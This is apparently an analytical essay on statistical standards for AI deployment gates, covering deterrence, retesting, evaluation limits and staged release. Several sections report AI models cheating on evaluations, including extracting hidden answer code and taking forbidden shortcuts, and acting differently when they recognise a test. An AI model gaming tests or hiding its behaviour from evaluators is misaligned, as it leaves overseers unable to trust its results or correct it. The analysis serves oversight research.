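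### Keeping bad candidates away

A developer decides whether to submit a model to the gate, and may already suspect what the tests are meant to find. Minimax regret leaves out this decision, but Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, builds a theory of regulation on it.

Suppose a company knows that its product is bad. A trial costs c, and approval would bring a profit of b. If the regulator's test passes bad products with probability α, the company expects to gain αb − c from a trial, and it will stay away if

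α < c / b.

The regulator therefore sets the chance of passing a bad product below the cost of testing divided by the profit from approval. It must publicly commit to this standard before companies decide whether to run a trial. It needs no prior on product quality, because the standard removes bad products whether they are common or rare.

Tetenov uses the theory to explain why regulators fix a low error rate first, although decision theory normally weighs both errors together. If a wrong approval always causes the same loss, a 5% error rate implies a loss ratio of 19 and a 1% rate implies 99. If the loss grows with how bad the product is, the implied ratios are 102 and 970. Tetenov thinks such ratios are hard to justify by dislike of losses alone. Deterrence is a better reason, because people can invent bad proposals almost without limit, and a lenient test would attract more of them.

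*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) shows that whether a trial deters companies from testing ineffective drugs depends on the profit from approval. Suppose a trial costs $10 million and passes 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective loses $5 million on average by running the trial, so only effective drugs reach the market. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company gains $40 million on average. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective. Cutting the pass rate for ineffective drugs to 0.5% makes testing them unprofitable again.

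The example leaves out the effective drugs that the stricter test would reject. Assuming normally distributed errors, a trial of the same size would pass about 46% of effective drugs at the 0.5% level, down from 80%. The regulator can avoid most of that loss by requiring a larger trial. A larger trial also costs the company more, so the regulator can allow a higher error rate.

The same thing happens at an AI gate. If a test costs $2 million and a release earns $1 billion, the limit on α is 0.2%. In the running example, the cutoff is then −0.88 and the gate halts 81% of acceptable models. If the developer has to pay for four independent tests, a total of $8 million, the limit rises to 0.8%, and a gate that averages the four scores halts only 6% of acceptable models.

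No single error rate deters bluffing in every market. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, puts the right level at around 15% for an average late-stage drug trial, much looser than the customary 2.5%. But Bates and colleagues find that some FDA pathways may be open to exploitation for very profitable drugs. A gate that used one error rate for both a minor model and a flagship would have the same problem.

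Deterrence also requires the developer to know that its model is dangerous. Tetenov extends the theory to companies that are unsure about their products, but a developer that believes its dangerous model is safe will still submit it, so the test has to catch it. Money already spent on training doesn't deter anyone either, because the developer has lost it whether or not it submits. The profit b should be lower for a developer that expects to pay for any disaster, so strong liability would allow a looser test.

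Bates and colleagues replace the yes-or-no decision with a licence to earn profit up to a limit that rises with the evidence. They measure the evidence with an e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the product is bad. If the limit is the cost of the trial multiplied by the e-value, a company with a bad product cannot expect to earn back more than it spent. The likelihood ratio in favour of a good product is an e-value. In the running example, it is 7.4 for a test score of 0 and 55 for a score of −1, so after a $2 million test the developer could earn up to $15 million or $109 million.

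The e-value scheme resembles Manski's partial approval, but its cap on sales serves to discourage bluffing. The cap limits a bluffer's earnings but does not directly limit harm to the public, so the scheme has the same weakness as partial approval when harm does not grow with sales. A developer with a $15 million licence might still sell access to the one customer who would cause the harm.

### Trying again after a failure

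A 5% false-pass rate applies to a single trial. If a company with a useless drug runs five independent trials and submits the best, its chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. At the cutoff of 1.00 in the running example, a dangerous model passes a single test 16% of the time and has a 58% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests.

Whether this encourages bluffing depends on the price of another attempt. In the version of the drug example where approval is worth $100 million, each trial loses a bluffer $5 million on average, so running five loses more. But if the first trial costs $10 million and the next four are free, the bluffer has a 23% chance of winning $100 million and comes out about $13 million ahead on average. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus show that something similar holds for studies that test many hypotheses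 at once. Regulators should tighten the standard for each hypothesis to the extent that research costs stay fixed as the number of hypotheses grows, and need no correction if costs rise in proportion. Rerunning an automated AI evaluation usually costs far less than building it, so AI gates are closer to the fixed-cost case.

The usual correction divides the error rate by the number of attempts. With five attempts at 1% each, the chance of a false pass is 4.9%, and bluffing loses money again. The gatekeeper can also benefit from retests. If the gatekeeper in the running example allows five independent tries and lowers the cutoff to 0.17, a dangerous model again has a 16% chance of passing, while an acceptable model's chance rises from 84% to over 98%. The harm comes from attempts that the gatekeeper does not count, so a developer should have to register each test before running it.

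With a running likelihood ratio, the gatekeeper doesn't need to fix the number of attempts in advance. In the sequential test described earlier, the gatekeeper released a model once the likelihood ratio in favor of its being safe reached 95 to 1. However long the developer keeps testing, a dangerous model has at most a 1-in-95 chance of ever reaching that level, provided the ratio includes every result and the likelihoods are right.

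Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, use this property to design contracts for a company that can stop testing whenever it likes. The regulator promises a payment, or permission to earn one, each time the evidence first reaches a milestone. A bad product reaches an evidence level of a with probability at most 1/a. So if the payments, each divided by its evidence level, add up to no more than the entry cost, a company can't expect to profit from entering a bad product. With an entry cost of $10 million, the regulator could offer $30 million at an evidence level of 10, another $300 million at 100 and another $4 billion at 1,000. Divided by their evidence levels, these payments come to $3 million, $3 million and $4 million, which add up to the entry cost.

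Under that scheme, the company keeps what it has earned even if later evidence is unfavourable to the product. Chugg and colleagues also analyse a version that pays only at the end, according to the final evidence. A gate for dangerous models would need something closer to the second version, or a right to withdraw access. Otherwise, a lucky early run could lead to a wide release that later tests would not support.

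### Who controls the testing

A fixed standard can also affect how much testing a developer does. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for research and wants approval whether or not its product is good, and an evaluator who wants to approve only good products. Both see each result as it arrives, and the company can give up at any time. The paper compares three ways of dividing power between them, which translate to a deployment gate as follows.

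| Arrangement | What the gatekeeper can do | Wrong releases | Needless halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer control | Accept or reject one final request | Most | Fewest |
| Commitment | Announce a standard at the start and keep to it | In between | In between |
| No commitment | Keep asking for more evidence | Fewest | Most |

A developer who controls the testing stops as soon as the evidence is just good enough for release. Suppose that p = 0.10, L = 100 and testing is free and comes in very small steps. The gatekeeper will accept a model once its probability of danger falls to 0.99%, so the developer tests until the probability reaches that level and then asks for release. Every acceptable model eventually passes, and so do 9% of dangerous ones. The expected loss is 0.90 per model, the same as if the gatekeeper halted every model without testing, so the developer gets more approvals and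 the gatekeeper gets no benefit from the tests.

If the gatekeeper can't commit to a standard in advance, it can keep demanding more research that the developer pays for. The developer expects this and gives up sooner, so some acceptable models never reach the market. To keep the developer testing, a gatekeeper who can commit promises a more lenient standard than it would otherwise apply, and both sides do better. The promise has to be binding, because once the developer has done the research, the gatekeeper would like to raise the standard.

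If research were free and delay did no harm, commitment would also be better for society than developer control. Henry and Ottaviani find that developer control is better when research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough. Developers then abandon fewer products under developer control, and the extra approvals benefit society because the evaluator ignores the company's gain and is therefore too strict. At an AI gate, tests are cheap compared with the stakes, which favours commitment, but a model's short commercial life makes delay expensive, which favours developer control.

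The best standard to commit to also depends on who sets it. If the company stands to earn a great deal, a regulator that counts research costs as well as the public's gains should commit to a stricter standard than it would apply if it chose after seeing the results. Otherwise, the company runs too many trials of unpromising products. Tetenov's deterrence argument supports the same conclusion.

Henry and Ottaviani also report a result by Andrew McClellan that weakens the case for a completely fixed standard. McClellan finds that the evaluator does best by committing in advance to a schedule instead of a single number. The standard starts high and falls when bad results would otherwise make the company give up, though never below the point where approval does more harm than good. A developer might exploit such a schedule if it could produce bad results on purpose, but the model rules this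 out by assuming that results are public and truthful.

### Rules against discretion

A fixed rule can depend on the test score, and even on a formula for p and L, but it cannot use information that its authors did not foresee. The most common complaint about fixed rules is that they throw information away, but the value of the unforeseen information has to be weighed against the risk that whoever interprets it is biased.

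Suppose that at L = 9 the rule fixes the cutoff at 1.00, based on a 10% prior, and experts then learn that 30% of a new class of models are dangerous. Keeping the rule gives an expected loss of 0.54 per model. An impartial gatekeeper who updates the prior lowers the cutoff to 0.32, which reduces the expected loss to 0.39. A developer that also updates the prior but counts only a tenth of the harm from a wrong release moves the cutoff the wrong way, to 1.48, which raises the expected loss to 0.86. In this case, discretion has a lower expected loss than the fixed rule if the gatekeeper gives a wrong release more than about a quarter of its proper weight. Discretion is therefore easier to defend for an independent regulator than for the company that built the model.

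Another objection is that a threshold written years ahead may measure the wrong thing. A benchmark can become easy for every model, and a new danger may have no test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most of the twelve companies it assessed scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. One reply is to fix the tolerated level of risk and let the tests change as knowledge improves. But whoever chooses the new tests then regains some of the discretion the rule was meant to remove. An outside body could approve the changes before the developer runs the tests.

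Companies can also rewrite the rules they set for themselves, as Anthropic did with its policy in 2026. The same assessment found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without a clear explanation, and that several measured risk relative to competitors, so their standards could all fall together. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

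A strict rule can fail to deter companies if they expect it to be loosened. In the example with a $10 million trial and a $1 billion profit, bluffing is unprofitable while a bad product's chance of approval is below 1%. A 0.5% standard meets that condition if companies expect it to last. But if they see more than an 11% chance that the regulator will return to the 5% standard before they apply, the average chance of approval rises above 1% and bluffing becomes profitable.

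Penalties could make a promise more credible, but existing ones are small. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, and it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A $1 million fine is 0.1% of the gain from a release worth $1 billion. Even without a fine, publishing a numerical tolerance constrains a company somewhat, because outsiders can see when the company raises it. If a company promises only to keep risk "acceptable", it can change its standard without revising the published text.

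## How much an evaluation result can show

The four positions first disagree about how strong the evidence from an evaluation can be. If the likelihood ratio stays close to 1 whatever the tests find, the deployment decision depends almost entirely on the prior and the loss ratio. Another test is then hardly worth running, and a standard announced in advance deters nobody, because dangerous models pass about as often as acceptable ones.

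In the running example at L = 100, release requires a result at least 11 times more likely from an acceptable model than from a dangerous one. Whether evaluators can get such a result depends mostly on how often a dangerous model misbehaves.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose evaluators send a model n independent prompts and it gives no harmful output. If a dangerous model gives harmful outputs at a rate q₁ and an acceptable one at a lower rate q₀, the likelihood ratio of this clean result is

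((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ.

Kaur sets q₀ at half of q₁ because a 50% reduction is the improvement most often claimed in safety reports. AdvBench is a widely cited set of 520 adversarial prompts. If a dangerous model fails on 1 prompt in 100, a clean run on AdvBench divides the odds of danger by about 14. In the running example, this lowers the probability of danger from 10% to 0.8%, which is low enough for release at L = 100. If a dangerous model fails on only 1 prompt in 1,000, the same clean run divides the odds by about 1.3 and lowers the probability only to 7.9%.

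Rare failures can still do damage when many people use a model. A model that gets a million risky requests a day and fails on 1 in 10,000 of them gives 100 harmful answers a day.

Kaur calculates that a regulator with L = 100 and even prior odds would need 915 clean prompts to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, and 92,097 to rule out 1 in 10,000. The table shows these figures alongside two variations that use the same formula.

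| Failure rate of a dangerous model | Even prior odds, acceptable model fails half as often | Even prior odds, acceptable model never fails | p = 0.10, acceptable model fails half as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | 459 | 478 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 4,603 | 4,813 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 46,050 | 48,156 |

Comparing a failure rate with half that rate roughly doubles the number of prompts needed, so the headline figures depend on what counts as acceptable. They also depend on assumed failure rates, since developers have published few estimates. Kaur, the paper's only author, calls its mathematics elementary, and the rule for zero counts behind it dates from 1983. The tenfold increase from row to row is a more robust result and holds in all three columns.

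A gate that required a clean run of 915 prompts would also halt about 99% of models that fail on 1 prompt in 200, even though such models are acceptable. Evaluators could instead update the ratio after each prompt, as in Wald's sequential test, and the acceptable model would then need about 3,000 prompts on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 in its favour. A single failure can also be evidence that a model is acceptable. A dangerous model that fails on 1 prompt in 100 should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so exactly one failure in 520 divides the odds of danger by about 7.

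The same calculation also gives the chance that a model with a known failure rate produces a clean run by luck. The next table, also from Kaur, lists these chances.

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
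| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight public test suites in the paper has 2,100 prompts, and a model that fails on one prompt in 10,000 would pass it with no failures about four times in five. A developer can still report an upper bound on the failure rate after a clean run. Zero failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts put the rate below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, with 95% confidence.

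A few hundred prompts can be enough to detect a common failure, so those who would test before choosing a default have a strong case when failures are common. If the failure is rare, a clean run barely changes the odds, and gatekeepers who disagreed about p and L before the test will still disagree after it.

### Similar prompts and skilled attackers

All these figures assume that the prompts are independent. Test authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by

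1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. If AdvBench had that structure, its 520 prompts would be worth about 153. A clean run would divide the odds of danger by 2.2 instead of 14, and in the running example the probability of danger would fall only to 4.9%, too high for release at L = 100. Kaur treats the correction as a rough approximation, but correlation within families always makes a clean run weaker evidence.

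Published results seldom allow a reader to make the correction. Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 gave 4 bad results among 328 prompts, which implies a rate between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the company drew five responses to each prompt and counted prompts rather than responses, so nobody outside can work out how often a single response went wrong. In nine such documents, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both failures and trials.

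Skilled red-teaming can avoid the need for very large numbers of test prompts. Suppose a red-team campaign breaks 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of 9. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to reduce the odds as much when dangerous models fail once in 1,000 prompts. If two independent campaigns both fail, the odds fall by a factor of 81, which is more than the running example needs at L = 100.

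A campaign that breaks 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones has the same headline success rate, but each failure to break a model divides the odds that it is dangerous by only 1.5. A gatekeeper would need six such failures. These rates are illustrative, and both are hard to estimate. Estimating the rate for dangerous models requires a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Estimating the rate for acceptable models requires running the same attack on models already judged acceptable by other means.

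### Errors that repetition leaves in place

More testing reduces random error, the scatter between one run and the next. This often takes relatively few trials, since Pilditch's stopping program could cut most of the planned ones without changing the conclusions. Systematic error is a gap between what the test measures and what the gatekeeper wants to know, and repeating the test makes the result more precise without closing that gap.

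Repeating an evaluation does not correct errors caused by weak elicitation or unrepresentative tests. If evaluators do not find the prompts, tools or training that bring out an ability, their tests will miss it however often they run them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of unrepresentative tests. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured, and more runs of those tests would not have revealed them. The company paused access, then restored it after building new tests and adding monitoring.

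Kaur measured one such gap by comparing two harmful-request benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. On two standard measures of textual similarity, prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks match what real attackers type. OpenAI described the general difficulty in a post quoted in РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), saying it wants models to behave as intended "across far more situations than we can ever test".

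The remaining cause is a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly had software that recognised an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode, so they would have passed the official test however many times it was repeated.

All three errors set a floor under what testing can achieve. Let s be the probability that a dangerous model passes every test of a given kind, however many the evaluators run. The other dangerous models fail on a share q of prompts, and acceptable models never fail. After n clean results the likelihood ratio is

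s + (1 − s)(1 − q)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, and s stays. With endless clean results, the posterior odds settle at

prior odds × s.

The gatekeeper can release only if these odds are below 1/L, so s, the share of dangerous models that would pass regardless, has to be below 1 / (L × prior odds). In the running example at L = 100, the limit is 9%. If s is above that, no number of clean results justifies release.

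The gatekeeper needs more clean prompts well before s reaches the limit. The table shows how many in the running example at L = 100, assuming the dangerous models that fail at all do so on 1 prompt in 100.

| Dangerous models that pass regardless (s) | Clean prompts needed for release |
|---|---|
| None | 240 |
| 5% | 316 |
| 8% | 450 |
| 8.9% | 679 |
| 9% or more | No number is enough |

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a clean record can mislead. In its example, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests, thinks it equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and assumes that a misaligned one would write insecure code 1% of the time. If all 1,000 results are clean, the odds of misalignment fall below 1 in 20,000. This holds only if the assistant's failure rate is the same in tests and in use. If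 a misaligned assistant instead has a 10% chance of behaving well throughout testing, the odds stop falling at about 1 in 10, and another 1,000 clean tests would not lower them.

The floor helps supporters of halting, but it also weakens their argument that a very strict standard need not amount to a ban. That argument relies on nine independent tests, which would pass 93% of acceptable models even at a loss ratio of L = 100,000. At that ratio, release also requires s to be below 0.00009, meaning that fewer than about 1 in 11,000 dangerous models would pass all nine tests for a shared reason. The standard amounts to a ban if nobody can show that s is this low.

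The other side can reply that dangerous models are rare. With a prior of p = 0.01 and L = 100, the limit on s is 0.99, so almost any evidence of safety is enough to proceed, even if the tests miss most dangerous models.

The limit applies to the combined evidence, which is a reason to vary the tests instead of lengthening them. If two kinds of test each miss a quarter of dangerous models, for unrelated reasons, about 6% get past both, which is below the 9% limit. OpenAI now combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and automated auditors that search for failures. According to РБК-Украина, the company believes that together these give stronger evidence than any one method. How much stronger depends on whether the same model could escape detection by all three.

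### Novices in a laboratory

Systematic error can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed the tests that eight developers used to judge whether models could help amateurs build biological weapons. Models had scored nearly perfectly on most of the published question sets. Ho and Berg regard a poor score as good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score as ambiguous, because question sets leave out much of what makes laboratory work hard. One harder set asks about problems in virology experiments, and expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. A model that beats them is more worrying, but even this test does not include any laboratory work.

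Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without their safety filters. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

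In the group with AI models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. The group with AI models did better on four of the five separate tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant in the full sample. After seeing the data, the team added an analysis that pooled the tasks. It estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the true effect was an increase.

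Only nine people finished, so the main comparison shows little. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but at the rates it observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The nine split four and five between the groups, which is about 2.4 times as probable if the models made no difference as it is if they doubled the odds. If a "dangerous" model is one that doubles the odds, the result lowers a 10% prior probability of danger to about 4.4%. A gatekeeper with L = 9, who was indifferent before the trial, would now release the model, but one with L = 100 would still hold it back. The other tasks mostly favoured the AI group, so counting them would make the result slightly less reassuring.

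This is still the best evidence that high benchmark scores can overstate practical danger, and it supports the case for proceeding. An upper limit of 2.6 times on a typical task also makes some of the largest claims about AI help for novices hard to defend, at least for those models. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. Newer models, better tools or more practised users could do better, and the participants did not have to find equipment and materials or link the steps into one project.

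Ho and Berg had expected even laboratory trials to leave room for argument. A trial can overstate the danger by supplying a working laboratory or setting tasks that are too easy, and understate it by ending before a determined attacker would give up. They judged existing tests too weak to show whether models could enable amateurs, so they thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4. People who favour testing first can reply that this trial was more informative than the question sets, and that a larger one with current models would be more informative still.

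### One model, three readings

A measurement can also depend on a scoring choice unrelated to sample size. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) estimates a model's time horizon, the length of software task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Even a routine estimate is imprecise. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

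METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, produced a much wider range. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
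|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

If a gate had halted any model with a horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed under METR's usual method and failed under the other two. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's most serious threshold for self-improvement. In terms of the expected-loss rule, METR relied largely on its prior.

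Supporters of proceeding can point out that a steady trend makes a good prior, and that it gave a usable answer when the direct test did not. But the trend is a poor guide to the case that supporters of halting fear most, a model that breaks from it. The episode is also a problem for people who want to fix the rule in advance. A rule that used METR's usual method would have produced a result of 11.3 hours, a figure METR does not trust, but without a fixed rule the developer could have argued for whichever treatment suited it.

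METR also took some comfort from the model's open misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch something worse. METR said it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A clean record is evidence of danger whenever a dangerous model is more likely than an acceptable one to produce it.

### Models that recognise a test

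Developers now measure how often models recognise that they are being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that examined whether six models respected warnings, both in tests and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models mentioned being tested in their written reasoning for 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

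Each of the six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Success depended on what the model thought the test was for. It succeeded 61.3% of the time when it worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it guessed that it was supposed to resist malicious instructions.

Here, models recognizing a test would lead to needless halts, so the finding strengthens the case for proceeding. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test cases only approximately match real ones and that six models are a small sample. The gap could also reverse if later models correctly guess a test's purpose more often, since they may then look better in tests than they are.

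An informal experiment suggests that this has already happened in one model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, LessWrong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it. When one added line said that the task was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). In 20 independent attempts, the chance of seeing no shortcuts is about 1 in 4,000 at a 34% rate and 23% at a 7% rate. The model still fails sometimes when it knows about the test, so there is no absolute floor here, but a clean run is much weaker evidence. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

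Older models also show this behaviour. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment on ten models, most of them older, in which researchers varied whether the prompt suggested that the answers might be monitored. When it did, the models followed a rule more often, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model.

A model's written reasoning may also understate how often it recognises a test. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model often recognised tests without saying so. For this reason, the company also looks for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity. The LessWrong author cheema (2026) reports the results for the later Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared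 with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

The 43% figure is a share of transcripts, so it can't be used as s, the probability that a dangerous model would pass every test. A model that notices a test might take more care, take less, or change in ways that don't affect safety. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no indication of the direction or size of the effect, which a gatekeeper would need to know. In May 2026, Anthropic had described the effects on Opus 4.8's behaviour as only modest. If that remains true, test results keep most of their value. But research that OpenAI published with Apollo Research in March stated that awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of some behavioural evaluations. So an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges.

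The direct way to estimate s is to run the tests on models known to be dangerous. Developers could train some models to misbehave in use but behave well under test, then have evaluators who do not know which models these are try to catch them. To show with 95% confidence that s is below 0.09, the limit in the running example at L = 100, evaluators would have to catch all of 32 independent models. At L = 1,000 the limit is 0.009, and they would have to catch all of 332. Even if they did, a model that became dangerous by accident, or that recognises tests more easily than the deliberately trained models do, might be harder to catch.

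## Whether waiting or a limited release teaches more

When tests don't settle whether a model is safe, a gatekeeper can wait for more evidence or release it to some users and watch what happens. In the two-period example from the case for halting, where the model had a 5% chance of being dangerous, waiting was worth 8.55. Releasing at once was worth 4.5, or 9.0 if the developer could withdraw a dangerous model after harm of 10. These figures are based on the assumption that the gatekeeper was sure to learn the truth by the end of the first period, whether by waiting or from use.

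In practice, neither kind of learning is certain. Let w be the chance that waiting for one period exposes a dangerous model, and u the chance that use exposes it in time to limit the harm to 10. A dangerous model that nobody exposes does the full harm of 100. Then

value of waiting = 3.55 + 5w

value of releasing now = 4.5 + 4.5u

and waiting is better only if

w > 0.19 + 0.9u.

If a limited release would expose no dangerous models in time (u = 0), waiting is better only if it would expose more than 19% of them, as in the earlier example. If the release would expose half of them, waiting would have to expose more than 64%. If the release would expose at least 90%, waiting cannot be better.

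A developer can also keep testing a model after releasing it. If waiting only means running more tests, the developer learns at least as much by running them during a release. Suppose the tests have the same chance w of exposing a dangerous model either way. Releasing now is then better if the harm done before withdrawal is below 19/w, which is 19 if the tests are certain to expose a dangerous model and 38 if they do so half the time. The best argument for waiting in this case is therefore that withdrawal would come too late to prevent most of the harm.

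Economists have studied the same choice for AI as a whole, and their answers differ mainly because they assume different things about how people learn.

### Learning that comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be harmful, and if it is, a disaster happens at an unknown date. Every sector using it then suffers damage that grows with the technology's power, and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

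Society learns only from the passage of time. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely to be coming, and the probability falls at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Early adoption therefore brings benefits but no information, and it exposes a sector to the risk of being stuck. A sector should switch when

yearly gain from switching > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being stuck × loss from being stuck.

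Sectors that could do the least damage should adopt the technology first, and the others should follow as the risk of disaster falls. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should usually be slow at first and speed up once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

A worked example in the working paper Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assumes an initial 20% probability of disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the example also covers lesser misuses. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology then cannot abandon it, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. The faster-growing technology should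 spread more slowly because its damage would also grow faster, and because its long-run benefits are so large that a short delay hardly matters.

Much of this caution comes from the 50% chance of being stuck. If the chance were 5% and the growth advantage 0.6 points, then under the formula the first sector would switch after about 4 years instead of 18, and the last after about 15 instead of 43.

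The example gives little support for holding back a single AI model for a few months. At the example's rate of learning, six months of waiting would have only a 2.5% chance of exposing a danger. Reaching the 19% needed in the two-period example would take more than four years. To learn faster, a gatekeeper has to do something during the wait, such as develop better tests.

Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might in practice teach society more or increase the risk. They also leave out ways of preventing misuse, which could make faster adoption the better choice. They say that nobody knows the right values for their parameters. Other economists have most directly challenged the assumption that learning does not depend on use.

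### Learning that comes from use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes that people discover harm by using AI. In his two-period model, a planner chooses what share of possible uses to allow in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this equals the share allowed, so allowing half of the uses gives a 50% chance and allowing all of them makes discovery certain.

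Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, does damage of 10 in each period if it is harmful, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. A planner who could learn nothing would allow it only if the probability of harm were below 10%. If use reveals harm and the planner can reverse adoption, full adoption is worthwhile up to a probability of about 17%. At 15%, for example, the first period brings an expected loss of 0.5, but the second brings an expected gain of 0.77 because the planner keeps AI only if it has proved harmless. Gans compares the first-period loss to a fee for the information.

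If adoption is permanent, the planner has to be more careful, and full adoption is best only if the probability of harm is below about 5.5%. Between about 5.5% and 12%, partial adoption is best, since it gives some chance of discovering the harm while limiting how much of it becomes permanent. At 10%, the planner should allow half of the uses. These figures come from Gans's payoff function because two of the conditions printed in the manuscript contain algebra errors.

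Gans compares learning from use with "lab learning", in which researchers can discover harm without anyone adopting the technology. The table shows how the chance to learn changes first-period adoption, compared with a world where no learning is possible.

| Source of learning | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if AI looks worthwhile, and possibly faster if it does not |
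| Laboratory | No change | Adopt more slowly if AI looks worthwhile, and no change if it does not |

Acemoglu and Lensman's result belongs in the bottom right of the table, and the argument for releasing early is strongest in the top left. In an opinion piece, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans says that AI's unintended consequences will probably be hard to reverse, so he recommends small experiments while damage can still be limited. This is closer to the advice for permanent adoption than to a full early release.

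The evidence in the previous section partly supports Gans. During limited internal use of a long-task model, OpenAI's staff saw failures that the company's existing tests had not captured, and models often behave differently when they recognise a test. Gans argues that laboratory learning works best when a system behaves in use as it did in the laboratory.

Gans's model also makes learning from use unusually easy. Full adoption reveals any harm by the end of the first period, and the worst damage doesn't have to happen first. The model has only one planner, but in reality a developer or country that waits can learn from other people's releases, so each has a reason to let somebody else go first. He notes that this kind of spillover usually leads to too little experimentation.

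### A trial release and a second decision

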